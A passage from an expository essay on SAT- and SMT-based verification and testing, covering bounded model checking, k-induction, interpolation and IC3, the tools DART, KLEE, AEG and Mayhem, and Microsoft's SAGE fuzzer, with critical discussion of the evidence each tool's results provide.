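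Experts had also cut many of the circuits down to a size that Forecast could handle. When Copty and colleagues undid those cuts, Thunder still solved most of the problems, including one with 12,011 latches and inputs. They didn't run Forecast on the larger circuits, which they considered far beyond its capacity, so these results don't directly compare the two tools.

The trial is also a good test of whether counterexamples take less time to find than proofs. For each of the 15 violations, Copty and colleagues knew the length k of the shortest counterexample. They ran Thunder with the limit set to k, where the formula is satisfiable, and again with k − 1, where it is unsatisfiable. The two formulas describe the same circuit and differ by only one step. Thunder finished both versions for 14 of the circuits, and it was faster on the unsatisfiable one in eight of them. The gap could be large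 in either direction. For circuit 12, Thunder took 378 seconds to find the counterexample and 139 seconds to prove the k − 1 formula unsatisfiable. For circuit 15, the times were 1,071 and 4,209 seconds.

Fourteen pairs is a small sample, and the unsatisfiable formulas had a slight advantage because they were one step shorter. Still, there is no sign in these results that refuting a bounded formula is generally much harder than satisfying one of about the same size. A full proof takes a lot of computation because it has to cover runs of every length.

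An experiment by Clarke and colleagues on a circuit that shares a resource between 15 users supports the same conclusion. SATO took 168 seconds to show that the correct circuit had no counterexample of length 10. When they broke the circuit by removing some of its timing assumptions, SATO found a two-step counterexample almost instantly. Much of this apparent advantage for bugs came from the smaller number of steps, since SATO needed only one second to rule out counterexamples of length 5 in the correct circuit.

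Later trials showed that the method had limits as a bug finder too. *A survey of recent advances in SAT-based formal verification* (Prasad, Biere and Gupta, 2005) describes an industrial comparison in which SAT-based bounded model checking was the most effective method for bugs less than 50 steps deep, and BDDs were better for deeper ones. Random simulation did about as well as the SAT solvers on the shallow, easy bugs.

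### Did bounded model checking drive the solvers?

The SAT solver GRASP appeared in 1996, two years before the first public talk on bounded model checking. These dates don't fit the common account that demand for fast SAT solvers began with bounded model checking. Marques Silva lists test generation for chips, timing analysis and logic verification as uses, and many of GRASP's benchmarks come from test generation. For that task, the solver looks for an input that would reveal a manufacturing fault, so a satisfying assignment is the desired output, even though nobody doubts the design.

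*SAT-solving in practice*, a tutorial by Claessen, Een and colleagues, mentions other early users. Artificial intelligence researchers were using SAT solvers for planning by 1992, and engineers used them during the 1990s to verify railway signalling, which the tutorial calls one of the first real successes of formal methods in industry. Siemens is the best evidence for the common account. The company had switched its circuit verification to a SAT-based check of bounded time intervals by 1996 or 1997, and the method's success led Siemens to work intensively on better solvers. But Siemens didn't publish the method, so it can't have had much influence on academic solvers such as GRASP.

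Moskewicz and colleagues published their paper on Chaff two years after the paper on bounded model checking, but none of the results they report come from bounded model checking problems. Chaff did best on formulas from a different method of verifying processors. In their introduction, they mention test generation, logic synthesis and theorem proving as applications.

In later accounts, people who built the solvers give bounded model checking some of the credit for solver progress. Marques-Silva and Malik (2018), in *Propositional SAT Solving*, write that the practical applications that followed GRASP, such as bounded model checking, software modelling and the routing of connections on programmable chips, pushed solvers to their limits and motivated the next generation, including Chaff. As co-authors of GRASP and Chaff, they were in a good position to know, although they were writing long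 afterwards. Prasad and colleagues go further, saying that one could call model checking one of the main driving forces behind SAT research in 2005. One of the three, Biere, co-invented bounded model checking.

Bounded model checking also led to improvements in solvers. When an engineer increases k, most of the formula stays the same, so solvers began to keep learned clauses from one run to the next. Prasad and colleagues report that this made solvers two or more times faster. But they also report that general rules for choosing the next guess, like Chaff's, did better than fixed variable orders designed for bounded model checking.

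Bounded model checking seems to have sped up progress in SAT solving that was already under way. Demand for better solvers came from hardware design more broadly and from planning. The annual SAT competition also contributed by collecting benchmarks and releasing the competing solvers.

### Bugs or proofs?

Claessen and colleagues say that bounded model checking caused a "paradigm shift" in industry, from concentrating on correctness to finding bugs. In *Bounded Model Checking*, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003) say that people often use model checking to find errors rather than to prove that there are none, and that in most realistic cases bounded model checking can't prove this.

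The shift was probably not abrupt, because BDD-based model checkers had been finding bugs for years. In 1992 Clarke and his students set out to verify the Futurebus+ standard, which keeps copies of data consistent between processors, and found several errors that nobody had noticed. In 1996 researchers at Bell Labs checked six properties of a communications chip that was almost finished. They proved five, and checking the sixth exposed a bug that could have lost transmissions. The designers fixed it within minutes, and the researchers then proved the sixth property.

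Marques-Silva and Malik write that the solver's main task in verification is to prove formulas unsatisfiable, which is why verification needs complete solvers rather than those that can only find solutions. This is compatible with a focus on finding bugs. An engineer who increases k from 0 and finds a bug at step 37 gets 37 "unsatisfiable" answers first. Most of the queries end in a small proof, as they did in SAGE, but the engineer reports the bug.

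The mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems in a benchmark set also provides very little evidence of what engineers wanted from solvers, because someone chose the mix. Copty and colleagues started from known violations and made a matching unsatisfiable problem for each one. The microprocessor formulas for Chaff included two sets of 100 satisfiable problems and a set of four unsatisfiable ones. These benchmarks are much more useful for evaluating the solvers themselves.

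### From bounded search back to proof

Several later methods use the same SAT solvers to prove a specification for runs of any length. To see how they differ, suppose that a three-bit counter goes 0, 1, 2 and back to 0, and that its specification is that it never reaches 7. The designers ignored the other values because the counter never takes them. If it started at 3, it would count on to 4, 5, 6 and 7.

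The simplest way to get a full proof from a bounded search is to search up to the completeness threshold. The counter's threshold is two steps, because by then it has visited every state it can reach, so a search with k = 2 is a full proof. But an ordinary 32-bit counter needs more than four billion steps to visit all its states. For large industrial circuits, even finding the threshold, or a close upper bound on it, was still an unsolved problem when Prasad and colleagues wrote their survey.

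Induction avoids the threshold. Ordinary induction would show that a good state (any state except 7) always leads to another good state. That fails here because 6 is good and leads to 7, although the counter never reaches 6. *k-induction*, which grew out of work by Gunnar Stålmarck and researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden, uses a longer stretch of the run. It has the solver look for two things:

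- a bad state among the first k states of a run from the start
- k good states in a row, starting anywhere, followed by a bad one

If both formulas are unsatisfiable, the system can never reach a bad state. For the counter, k = 4 isn't enough, because 3, 4, 5, 6 is a row of four good states followed by 7. But k = 5 works, because a row of five good states followed by 7 would have to start with a state that leads to 3, and no state does.

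This version can still fail if the system can loop. If an input could pause the counter, for example, the counter could stay at 6 for any number of steps before moving to 7, so no k would be large enough. Claessen and colleagues give a remedy that requires all the states in the row to be different. A finite system has only finitely many states, so the rows can't grow forever and the method eventually returns a proof or a counterexample. This may take a very long time, and the extra requirement can make the formulas harder to solve. The one inductive proof in the Motorola trial was the simplest case, with k = 1.

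Interpolation, which Kenneth McMillan introduced in 2003, uses a failed search for bugs to help prove that there are none. When the solver refutes a bounded formula, the refutation usually relies on only some facts about the states after the first step. Those facts describe a set that contains every state the system can be in after one step, and perhaps some others. For the counter, the only state after one step is 1, but the refutation may have used only the fact that the count is below 3. The checker then starts again from this larger set, which contains 0, 1 and 2. The counter never leaves the set, so the set stops growing and the proof is complete.

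If the larger set leads to a bad state, the alarm may be false, so the checker tries again with a larger k. Prasad and colleagues report that interpolation did better in practice than the other complete methods of the time. They also point out that it finds bugs no faster than plain bounded model checking.

IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, uses many small queries about single steps instead of unrolling the system. In outline, the solver finds that 6 leads to 7, so IC3 tries to show that the counter can't reach 6. This may take it back through 5 and 4 to 3, which no state leads to. It can then rule these states out, and it tries to widen each exclusion into a short clause that rules out many states at once. Once the remaining states lead only to one another, they form an invariant. In the earlier example of the x + 3 loop, a person or another program had to supply the invariant.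 If the backward search reaches the initial state instead, the states along the way are a counterexample.

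## Laboratory experiments: generating tests and exploits with SMT solvers

Programs work on numbers and arrays, so a SAT solver can't process a question about the x + 3 function until another program translates the addition into logic. SMT solvers do this translation and convert the answer back into numbers. Between 2005 and 2012, researchers used them, along with some simpler constraint solvers, to build tools that generate test cases and, eventually, attacks.

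### From machine words to input bytes

STP is an SMT solver that a Stanford group built for its bug finder EXE. As Cadar, Ganesh and colleagues explain in *EXE* (2006), STP first simplifies the formula with algebra, for example by replacing x + (−x) with 0, and then removes the arrays. Finally it *bit-blasts* the formula, replacing each machine word with one true/false variable per bit and each operation with the logic of a circuit that performs it. An off-the-shelf SAT solver then searches for values that satisfy the resulting formula.

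Take the condition x + 3 = 13 on a machine with 4-bit numbers. The circuit for addition works like addition on paper, column by column with a carry:

| Column | Bit of 3 | Carry in | Bit of 13 | Bit of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row forces one bit of x, so the SAT solver never has to guess. From the bottom up, the last column reads 1010, which is binary for 10. Multiplication and division need much larger circuits, and formulas with many of these operations usually take longer to solve.

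Arrays are harder because a program may read or write at a position that depends on the input. Suppose a program writes 0 to a[i], writes 1 to a[j], and then tests whether a[i] is still 0. STP uses the rule that reading position i after a write to position j gives the new value if i = j, and otherwise the value position i held before. So a[i] is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, and the solver can find one input that passes the test and another that fails it.

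STP replaces other reads at unknown positions with new variables. The formula then needs conditions stating that equal positions hold equal values, and a thousand reads from one array would require 499,500 of them. STP leaves these conditions out at first, checks any solution against the original formula, and adds conditions only when the solution violates them. If the shorter formula is unsatisfiable, STP stops.

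The solver's unknowns are the bytes of an input, such as a file or a network packet, so its solution is a test case. For a 32-bit x on an ordinary PC, the solution x = 10 is stored as the four bytes 10, 0, 0, 0. EXE writes those bytes to a file, and a developer can check the result by running the original program on them, without trusting EXE or STP.

Cadar and colleagues timed STP on 8,495 queries from their own test programs. STP took 110 seconds, while CVCL, their previous solver, took more than 60,000 seconds and exceeded the one-minute limit on 546 queries. They had tuned STP on similar queries, so the speedup of about 550 times probably overstates its general advantage, but STP also shared first place in its division of a 2006 solver competition.

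### DART and CUTE

EXE had two predecessors that used a linear-programming library instead of an SMT solver. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) describes the earlier one, a Bell Labs tool that starts a C function on random inputs and then steers it down new paths by negating conditions, as SAGE later did with whole applications.

DART's solver could handle only linear arithmetic. One of the paper's example programs tests whether x³ > 0 and later aborts if x > 0 and y = 10. An engine that relied on symbolic reasoning alone would get stuck at the x³ condition, but DART follows the branch the real run took and solves the later conditions that it can. If the first random x is positive, which happens about half the time, the next run reaches the abort.

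DART records each such shortcut, because the search may then have missed some paths. Godefroid and colleagues prove that every bug DART reports is real, and that if DART stops without reporting one, no input makes the program abort. Otherwise it runs forever. DART can therefore produce proofs as well as find bugs, and it did both on a small program that controls an air conditioner. Six runs covered every path for a single input message and proved that none violated the specification. For two messages, the seventh run found a violation that a random tester had a one in 2^64 chance of hitting.

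Proof was much harder for a 400-line implementation of the Needham-Schroeder protocol, in which two parties confirm each other's identity. The protocol has a known flaw that lets an intruder impersonate one of them. The number of runs grew quickly with the number of messages:

| Messages | Runs | Time | Attack found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | under 1 s | no |
| 2 | 85 | under 1 s | no |
| 3 | 6,260 | 22 s | no |
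| 4 | 328,459 | 18 min | yes |

These results depend on a model of what the intruder can do. Without one, DART reported a violation after only 664 runs, but the "intruder" could in effect guess secret keys, because DART solved the conditions that compared the input with the secret. The implementation also had an option meant to fix the flaw. DART found a violation with that option enabled, and the programmer confirmed that the fix was incomplete.

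Godefroid and colleagues then ran DART on oSIP, an internet telephony library, and crashed 65% of its roughly 600 public functions. Most crashes happened because a function didn't check for null pointers. oSIP's documentation didn't specify whether callers were allowed to pass them, so it was unclear how many of the crashes were bugs. One was clearly a bug, since an outsider could crash the message parser with an oversized message.

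*CUTE* (Sen, Marinov and Agha, 2005) extended the method to inputs such as linked lists. The tool starts with a null pointer and adds an element to the list when a path constraint requires one. Sen and colleagues tried it on SGLIB, a popular library of data structures in which they didn't expect to find bugs. It found a crash and an infinite loop, each in about a second. To keep its constraints simple, CUTE tracks only whether pointers are null or equal to each other, so it can't work out that i = j matters in the array example above.

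### EXE and the packet filters

EXE's exact treatment of memory removed that limitation. When both directions of a branch are possible, EXE copies the running process and follows both, rather than rerunning the program for every path. Before each division or memory access, it uses STP to check whether any input that follows the current path would cause an error. If STP returns "unsatisfiable", that operation is safe for every input on the path, whereas an ordinary test checks only one input.

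Cadar and colleagues tested EXE on packet filters, small programs that tell an operating system which network packets to pass on. The operating system checks each filter and then interprets its instructions one by one. When EXE ran the checker and the interpreter on unknown instructions, each branch determined part of an instruction, so the search produced filters as test cases. EXE found four errors in Linux's implementation and two buffer overflows in FreeBSD's, even though the FreeBSD code was small, mature and heavily inspected.

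A million random filters and packets covered 57% of the blocks of code in the FreeBSD version and followed only 131 different paths. EXE reached the same coverage with 75 tests.

### Path explosion

A program with 40 independent branches has 2^40 paths, or about a trillion. This growth is called *path explosion*. It is usually less severe than the formula suggests, because earlier conditions often determine later ones. Cadar and colleagues measured this in five programs. In four of them, fewer than a fifth of the input-dependent branches could go both ways. In the fifth, a server that assigns network addresses, more than half could.

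Even so, Godefroid writes in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* that executing every feasible path doesn't scale to large, realistic programs. In a talk also titled *DART*, Sen (2009) calls path explosion a primary challenge for concolic testing. Unlike a prover, a bug finder can respond by leaving some paths unexplored.

### How KLEE works

In *KLEE* (2008), Cadar, Dunbar and Engler describe a complete redesign of EXE that deals with path explosion in several ways. KLEE represents each unfinished path as a *state*, made up of the contents of memory and the path constraint, and forks the state at any branch that can go either way. EXE used a separate operating-system process for each path, but KLEE keeps all its states in one process, where they share any memory they haven't changed. With a gigabyte of memory, it held over 50,000 states at its peak on a typical program.

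KLEE alternates between two ways of choosing which state to run next. The first starts at the root of the tree of branches and picks a side at random at each fork, with equal odds. If a loop has produced thousands of states on one side of a fork and the other side has only one, that one state is still chosen half the time. The second favours states close to code that no test has reached.

Programs also interact with the outside world, for example by reading files or checking the time, and KLEE needs a model of that world to explore what would happen if it behaved differently. Cadar and colleagues wrote about 2,500 lines of C that model roughly 40 operating-system calls. In the model, a file can consist entirely of unknown bytes, and a call can fail as it would on a full disk. Mistakes in the model can cause false alarms, so a separate tool recreates the files and failures and reruns each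 test on the ordinary program.

Solving constraints still took most of the time, and KLEE saves much of it by not calling the solver. If the constraints are i < j, j < 20 and k > 0, KLEE ignores k when it checks whether i can be 20. It also stores the results of earlier queries. A solution to "i < 10 and j = 8" also solves "i < 10", and it may solve a longer list of constraints, which KLEE can check quickly. If a list has no solution, adding constraints to it can't produce one.

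Cadar and colleagues ran the Coreutils programs (described below) for five minutes each without these two optimisations, and then repeated the same work with them. The averages per program were:

| Optimisation | Queries to the solver | Total time | Time in the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13,717 | 300 s | 281 s |
| Dropping unrelated constraints | 13,717 | 166 s | 148 s |
| Reusing old answers | 8,174 | 177 s | 156 s |
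| Both | 699 | 20 s | 10 s |

The two work best together because shorter queries are more likely to match an old one.

### The Coreutils experiment

Coreutils is a collection of basic commands, such as ls and sort, that comes with most Linux systems. Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE for about an hour on each of the 89 stand-alone programs in Coreutils, treating a few short command-line arguments and small files as unknowns. They then ran the resulting tests on the ordinary programs and counted the lines of code that the tests executed. They mainly compared the results with those of the developers' own test suite, which had been built up over fifteen years.

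| | KLEE | Developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all lines | 84.5% | 67.7% |
| Mean per program | 90.9% | 68.4% |
| Median per program | 94.7% | 72.5% |
| Programs with every line covered | 16 | 1 |

The paper credits a run of about 89 hours with KLEE's lead of 16.8 percentage points, which is slightly generous. Coverage was 79.9% until the team reran the programs with failing system calls, and the 89 hours don't seem to include those reruns. Without them, KLEE would still have led by 12.2 points. The team also gave eight programs larger inputs after seeing disappointing coverage.

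Coverage measures only which lines a test executes. The developers' tests usually check that a program prints the right output, while KLEE's tests detect crashes and failed assertions. A sorting program that never crashes but always sorts incorrectly could pass a KLEE suite that covers every line.

KLEE's bug count doesn't have this weakness. Cadar and colleagues report 56 serious bugs across 452 applications: 10 in Coreutils, 24 in Busybox (a similar collection for small devices), 21 in the Minix operating system's tools and one in HiStar, a research operating system. The Coreutils developers had already fixed one of their ten bugs, and they confirmed and fixed the others within two days. The Minix developers hadn't replied by publication, so the 21 bugs in its tools had no outside confirmation.

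One of the Coreutils bugs had been in pr, a program that prepares text for printing, since at least 1992. To expand a tab, pr calculates how many spaces remain until the next tab stop. This calculation relies on the current position never being negative, but backspaces can make it negative. With tab stops every 8 characters, seven backspaces followed by a tab make pr write 15 spaces into a buffer that has room for 8.

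Cadar and colleagues compared 67 Coreutils programs with their Busybox counterparts to look for wrong outputs as well as crashes. KLEE ran both versions on the same unknown input and used the solver to find a value that would make their outputs differ. Each version served as a specification for the other. Most of the differences were features that Busybox lacked, but three were serious errors. For instance, Busybox's comm, which compares two files, could treat different files as identical. The method misses any mistake that both versions share.

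If the solver finds no difference on a path, it has proved the two versions equivalent on that path. In one demonstration with only two paths, KLEE proved that a fast method of computing remainders gives the same result as the ordinary method for every pair of 32-bit numbers with a non-zero divisor. For the utilities, Cadar and colleagues report proofs only for the paths KLEE explored.

### Finding the same bugs again

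In August 2010, a user wrote to KLEE's mailing list that he couldn't reproduce the Coreutils bugs. Cristian Cadar (2010) replied that the current version no longer found the bugs in mkdir and mkfifo, although a version from the previous October apparently did. He didn't know why. Daniel Dunbar, KLEE's main author, wrote that the paper used a version from before the public release, and that the project had no good tests to check that KLEE still found its old bugs. KLEE's *OSDI'08 Coreutils Experiments* page warns that changes to KLEE and the software it depends on have considerably altered its behaviour on Coreutils.

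The paper prints the inputs that trigger the bugs, so anyone with the old version of Coreutils can still check that the bugs are real. The coverage figures are harder to verify, because they depend on KLEE's search and on settings that the project has since removed.

The choice of Coreutils also limits what the experiment can show. Its programs were a demanding test in one respect, since millions of people used them and few crashing bugs remained. Cadar and colleagues also included every stand-alone program, so they couldn't report only the successes. But even with library code, most of the programs had fewer than 5,000 executable lines. Unlike a web browser or a database, they also do their work in one short run and, as the project's page explains, show most of their behaviour with two or three options and two small inputs. The comparison with Busybox was possible only because a published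 standard specifies what both sets of commands should do. KLEE couldn't handle programs with threads or unknown floating-point numbers.

### What the tools had to beat

The researchers who built DART, CUTE, EXE and KLEE also ran the tests and, apart from the full Coreutils suite, mostly chose the targets. They usually compared their tools with a random tester that generated inputs blindly, which is easy to beat on programs with branches like the one in the x + 3 function. Coverage-guided fuzzers, which keep the inputs that reach new code, would have been a tougher comparison, but they came into wide use several years later.

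The team gave the random tester the same settings as KLEE and ran it for 65 minutes on each of 15 randomly chosen Coreutils programs. It covered less code than either KLEE or the developers' tests. Giving it 44% more tests raised its average coverage by only one percentage point, so more time probably wouldn't have helped much. The comparison measured only coverage, so it doesn't show how many of KLEE's ten crashes the random tester would have found.

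KLEE was also faster than Cadar and colleagues had expected. On 11 of the 15 programs, it was at most a few times slower than the random tester at completing paths, and on three of those it was faster. KLEE runs the shared beginning of many paths only once, whereas a random tester starts again each time. On the other four programs, KLEE was 7 to 220 times slower. By Böhme and Paul's bound, a systematic tester 220 times slower than a random one should reach 99% confidence later, even if it is otherwise ideal. The random tester spent about 13 milliseconds per test on preparation, and a purpose-built one might need less.

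### From a crash to an exploit

A crash shows that a program has a bug, but not whether an attacker could use it. Some memory errors let an attacker choose which instructions the program runs next, and an *exploit* is an input that does this. A solver can search for one if the engineer adds a condition to the path constraint:

(the input follows this path) and (the attacker controls the next instruction)

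If the x + 3 function used y as the address of its next instruction, an attacker could make it jump to any address t by using the solver to find an x with x + 3 = t. The solver would return t − 3. In a real program, the second condition must describe how the input ends up in memory when the error occurs. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this kind of attack fails on this path, but another path or another kind of attack might still work.

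Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a complete system of this kind, described in *AEG* (2011). They treat exploit generation as a verification problem in which the specification describes a successful attack, and a satisfying assignment is the exploit. AEG searches a program's source code for memory errors, then examines the compiled program to find its memory layout. To limit path explosion, it can restrict its search to inputs that meet a condition likely to lead to an error, such as a minimum length. The team analysed 14 open-source projects and generated 16 exploits, two of them for previously unreported vulnerabilities.

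Most software comes without source code, so the group's next system, Mayhem (2012), needed only the compiled program. It forks states as KLEE does until memory runs short, then saves some to disk and resumes them later. It treats reads from unknown addresses as array lookups but picks a single concrete address for each write, which saves time but may miss some attacks. Mayhem produced working exploits for 29 vulnerabilities in Linux and Windows programs, two of them previously undocumented. A later version won the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest between automated systems.

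Running a working exploit shows that the bug is serious, a question that DART's crashes in oSIP left open. But neither system was designed to overcome the main defences in operating systems, such as placing code and data at unpredictable addresses or preventing data from being executed as code, so many of these exploits would fail on a machine with those defences switched on. Both systems also focused on a few well-understood kinds of memory error.

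As in the earlier studies, the researchers chose the targets themselves. Others had already reported the vulnerabilities behind 14 of AEG's 16 exploits and 27 of Mayhem's 29, so the teams worked mostly on programs known to be vulnerable. The results are good evidence that a solver can turn a suitable memory error into an exploit without human help, but much weaker evidence about how often such a system would find an exploitable error in a program nobody had examined.

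## The production record of whitebox fuzzing at Microsoft

DART and KLEE ran on small programs, mostly chosen by the researchers who built the tools. SAGE, Microsoft's whitebox fuzzer, ran for years on hundreds of large applications that other people had picked. It mostly tested parsers, the code that reads files. Windows has parsers for hundreds of file formats, and a memory error in one can let an attacker take over a computer with a corrupted picture or document.

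### One symbolic run, thousands of tests

SAGE starts with a valid file and works as follows:

1. Run the program on the file under AppVerifier, a tool that forces a crash when the program misuses memory.
2. If there is no crash, record every machine instruction of the run.
3. Replay the recording symbolically, with each byte of the file as an unknown, and collect the path constraint.
4. Negate each condition in the path constraint in turn, keep the conditions that come before it, and pass the result to the SMT solver Z3.
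5. Turn each solution into a new file, run the program on it, and rank the files by how many new instructions they reach. Return to step 2 with the best one.

Step 4 is the core of *generational search*. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar illustrate it in *SAGE* with a program that reads four characters, counts how many match the word "bad!" in the right place, and aborts if all four do. On the input "good", none match, so the path constraint has four conditions, starting with "the first character isn't b". SAGE negates each one to get the first generation of inputs, "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!".

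SAGE then generates new inputs from each of these. It negates only the conditions after the one it negated to produce that input, so that it doesn't explore the same path twice. The later generations have six, four and one inputs, and the last input is "bad!". Together with "good" and the first generation, they cover all 16 paths.

A depth-first search negates only the last condition, so it gets at most one new test from each symbolic run. This matters little for a four-character program, but a symbolic run of a large application is slow. Bounimova and colleagues give these figures for one run of an Office application on a 47-kilobyte file:

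| | |
|---|---|
| Instructions executed | 1,455,506,956 |
| Constraints sent to Z3 | 25,958 |
| Satisfiable (new tests) | 2,980 |
| Unsatisfiable | 22,978 |
| Solver timeouts | 0 |
| Time for symbolic execution | 2,745 s |
| Time for solving | 953 s |

Symbolic execution and solving took about an hour and produced an average of one new test every 1.2 seconds. A depth-first search would have spent 46 minutes on the same symbolic execution to get one test.

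### The discarded proofs

Most of the queries in this run were unsatisfiable, partly because SAGE keeps all the earlier conditions when it negates a later one. If an input has passed a test that x is greater than 9, it can't fail a later test that x is greater than 5. A negated condition near the end of a long path has to agree with thousands of earlier ones, so the query rarely has a solution.

Each "unsatisfiable" answer was a proof about one path, but SAGE discarded them all. Bounimova and colleagues describe dropping unsatisfiable constraints as harmless for finding bugs. Even if SAGE had kept the answers, they would not have added up to a proof about the whole application. In the same run, SAGE dropped another 193,953 constraints unsolved because they exceeded a limit, and any of those could have led to a new path. One such limit caps how often SAGE may negate the same branch.

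The team built a logging system, SAGAN, to collect data from every run. In a sample of 304,190 symbolic runs on about 300 applications, SAGE generated and solved almost 130 million constraints, or 426 per run on average. In about half of the runs, at most a tenth of the constraints were satisfiable. In 90% of the runs, the average query took 0.1 seconds or less. Bounimova and colleagues also say that 90% of all constraints were solved that quickly, which is a slightly different claim, because the per-run figure counts every run equally, however many queries it contains.

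Z3 was fast partly because SAGE made the queries easy. Like KLEE, SAGE dropped unrelated conditions before each query, which often removed more than 90% of the path constraint. The rest was mostly a list of conditions joined by "and", which solvers usually handle well.

The team also found from the logs that the slowest runs spent much of their time on unsatisfiable constraints, so it capped both the time spent generating constraints and the number generated. In the next session, each machine's job completed 5.3 times as many symbolic runs and generated 12 times as many constraints. These caps leave paths unexplored, so a prover couldn't have used them.

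Long production runs exposed faults in SAGE itself. In one session, 62% of about 300 jobs had failures in symbolic execution, mainly because a compiler change had altered the programs under test. Before SAGAN, a job could stop without anyone noticing for weeks. A second system, JobCenter, assigned jobs to free machines and restarted them after interruptions.

### The Windows 7 figure

In its best-known result, SAGE found roughly a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. Testers usually ran SAGE last, so static analysis and random fuzzing had already missed those bugs. This is good evidence that the solver added something to the tools Microsoft was already using.

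The production record doesn't show how the methods compare on fresh software, since nobody reports running SAGE first and then counting what random fuzzing added. Under Böhme and Falk's law, random fuzzing was already at a disadvantage when SAGE ran. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, like Böhme and Paul, recommend starting with random tests and switching methods once the easy bugs are gone.

In the slides *Tests from Proofs*, Godefroid (2011) notes that the testers had used SAGE on only about two thirds of the applications, so he scales its share of the bugs found up from a third to a half. This is probably a little too high. Suppose there are three applications, the other fuzzers find four bugs in each, and SAGE finds three more in each of two. SAGE has then found 6 of the 18 bugs, or a third, but its share on the two applications it tested is 6 of 14, or 43%.

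Outsiders can't check any of these shares because Microsoft kept the totals confidential. Godefroid says only that SAGE found hundreds of bugs in hundreds of applications. SAGE's developers also wrote these accounts of its success. Their data come from production runs without controls, and they didn't choose the applications, the settings, or the length of the runs.

The claim that SAGE saved millions of dollars is even harder to check. Godefroid and colleagues assume that a security update costs each user a tenth of a cent, or a million dollars across a billion computers. Finding a bug with SAGE saved that money only if someone would otherwise have discovered it after release and Microsoft would have issued a separate patch for it.

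The slides contain one figure that bears on how many failures SAGE prevented. By June 2011, Microsoft had issued fewer than five security bulletins for all the Windows 7 parsers that SAGE had tested. But there is no comparable figure for parsers SAGE hadn't tested, and Godefroid thought many attackers had probably moved on to other companies' software, such as Adobe's.

The amount of computing is better documented, though the figures vary with the date of the source. Godefroid's slides give more than 200 machine-years, a manuscript by Bounimova and colleagues gives more than 400, and their published 2013 paper gives more than 500. Both versions of the paper give 3.4 billion constraints, so the team apparently updated only the machine-years. Later deployments have exceeded SAGE's record for solver use.

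### Customers who could refuse

Microsoft required its developers to fuzz any code that handles untrusted input, but it didn't require them to use SAGE. The Windows and Office divisions had their own fuzzing labs, and the SAGE team had to persuade the divisions to provide machines. Bounimova and colleagues write that they gained the divisions' trust by consistently finding security-critical bugs that competing fuzzers had missed.

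Godefroid, Levin and Molnar describe some early cases in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*. In one, the team gave an alpha version of SAGE to testers of a compressed file format, whose parser had already been through extensive random fuzzing. SAGE found a stack overflow and an infinite loop, and the developers fixed both within a week.

The team also tried SAGE on a famous bug. In April 2007 Microsoft had rushed out a patch for the code that reads ANI files, the format for animated cursors. An earlier patch had made the parser check the length of the first header record in a file but not of any later ones. Random fuzzing had missed this, apparently because every file the testers started from had only one header. SAGE also started from a file with one header, but after 7 hours 36 minutes and 7,706 tests on a single processor core, it changed another record into a second header and crashed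 the parser. The team knew the bug was there, but SAGE had no information about the file format.

It also helped that SAGE works on compiled programs. A product group didn't have to hand over source code or change how it built its software, and the same tool worked for every programming language.

These conditions favoured bug finding. A team that has to win over its users by finding new crashes has little reason to spend machine time proving that a parser has none left. The production record therefore reflects what Microsoft's testers wanted from a solver as well as what solvers do best.

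### Turning the fuzzer back into a prover

In his slides, Godefroid asks when Microsoft could safely stop fuzzing a program, and he ends with a timeline that has "Verification" at 2015. That year, Christakis and Godefroid published *Proving Memory Safety of the ANI Windows Image Parser*, a proof about the parser with the famous bug. They chose this parser partly because it was one of the smallest image parsers in Windows. Their specification was that no ANI file can make the parser access memory out of bounds. It excludes errors that the file's contents can't influence, such as a crash after a failed system call.

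As EXE did, SAGE uses its solver to look for an out-of-bounds position at each memory access that depends on the file.

A proof depends on the "unsatisfiable" answers, so Christakis and Godefroid had to remove the shortcuts that made SAGE a fast bug finder. They switched off the limits on negating branches and checked that Z3 never timed out, that SAGE could process every instruction, and that every new input followed the path SAGE had predicted.

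Christakis and Godefroid concentrated on 47 functions that do most of the parsing. Starting with the simplest, they proved 34 safe by running every path, with a limit of 12 hours per function. They proved one more safe after setting a fixed number of repetitions for its loops. The remaining 12 had too many paths, so the researchers used *summaries*, formulas that describe what a function does without listing its paths again for every call.

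In one of their examples, a program calls a function on each of 100 numbers to test whether it is positive, and fails if exactly three are. Each call can go two ways, so the program has 2^100 paths. The engine can instead summarize the function as "returns 1 if x > 0, and 0 otherwise" and use 100 copies of that formula. It then needs at most four tests, two for the branches of the function and two for the final check. Many components of the ANI parser report only success or failure to the rest of the program, so their summaries were simple and only five summaries were needed.

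The whole project took three months, and nobody had to annotate the code. But the proof holds only under several assumptions:

- The file is at most 110 bytes long.
- Each frame of the animation contains at most one image, and the numbers of frames and steps are fixed in advance.
- The tools themselves are free of errors that would invalidate the proof.
- Someone has fixed the overflows found along the way, apart from some that Christakis and Godefroid considered harmless or intentional.

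The limit on file size is severe. SAGE found the 2007 bug starting from a file of about 10,000 bytes. The last step of the proof took 67 minutes for 100-byte files and just over seven hours for 110-byte files, more than six times as long. If the time kept growing at that rate, 120-byte files would take almost two days.

The attempt also turned up new bugs in a parser that Microsoft had fuzzed for years with SAGE and other tools. When the parser reserved memory for an icon, it relied on the image sizes declared in the file. If the declared sizes were too small, it later read past the end of the reserved memory. Microsoft fixed these overflows, which were probably hard to exploit. Christakis and Godefroid conclude that, under their assumptions, the parser is unlikely to contain any more overflows that an attacker could control.

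Christakis and Godefroid (2016) then used what they had learned to improve the fuzzer. *IC-Cut* automated the choice of functions to analyse separately, which they had previously made by hand. It analyses a function separately if the earlier part of the run places no conditions on the file data the function receives, and if the rest of the program tests at most one of the function's outputs. In their experiments, IC-Cut found at least as many bugs as generational search and covered at least as much code, in much less time. They tested it on the ANI parser, which had given them the idea, so the gain may be smaller on other programs. IC-Cut can also identify functions that it has tested exhaustively, but they present it as a search strategy and claim verification only under certain restrictions.

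### What became of SAGE

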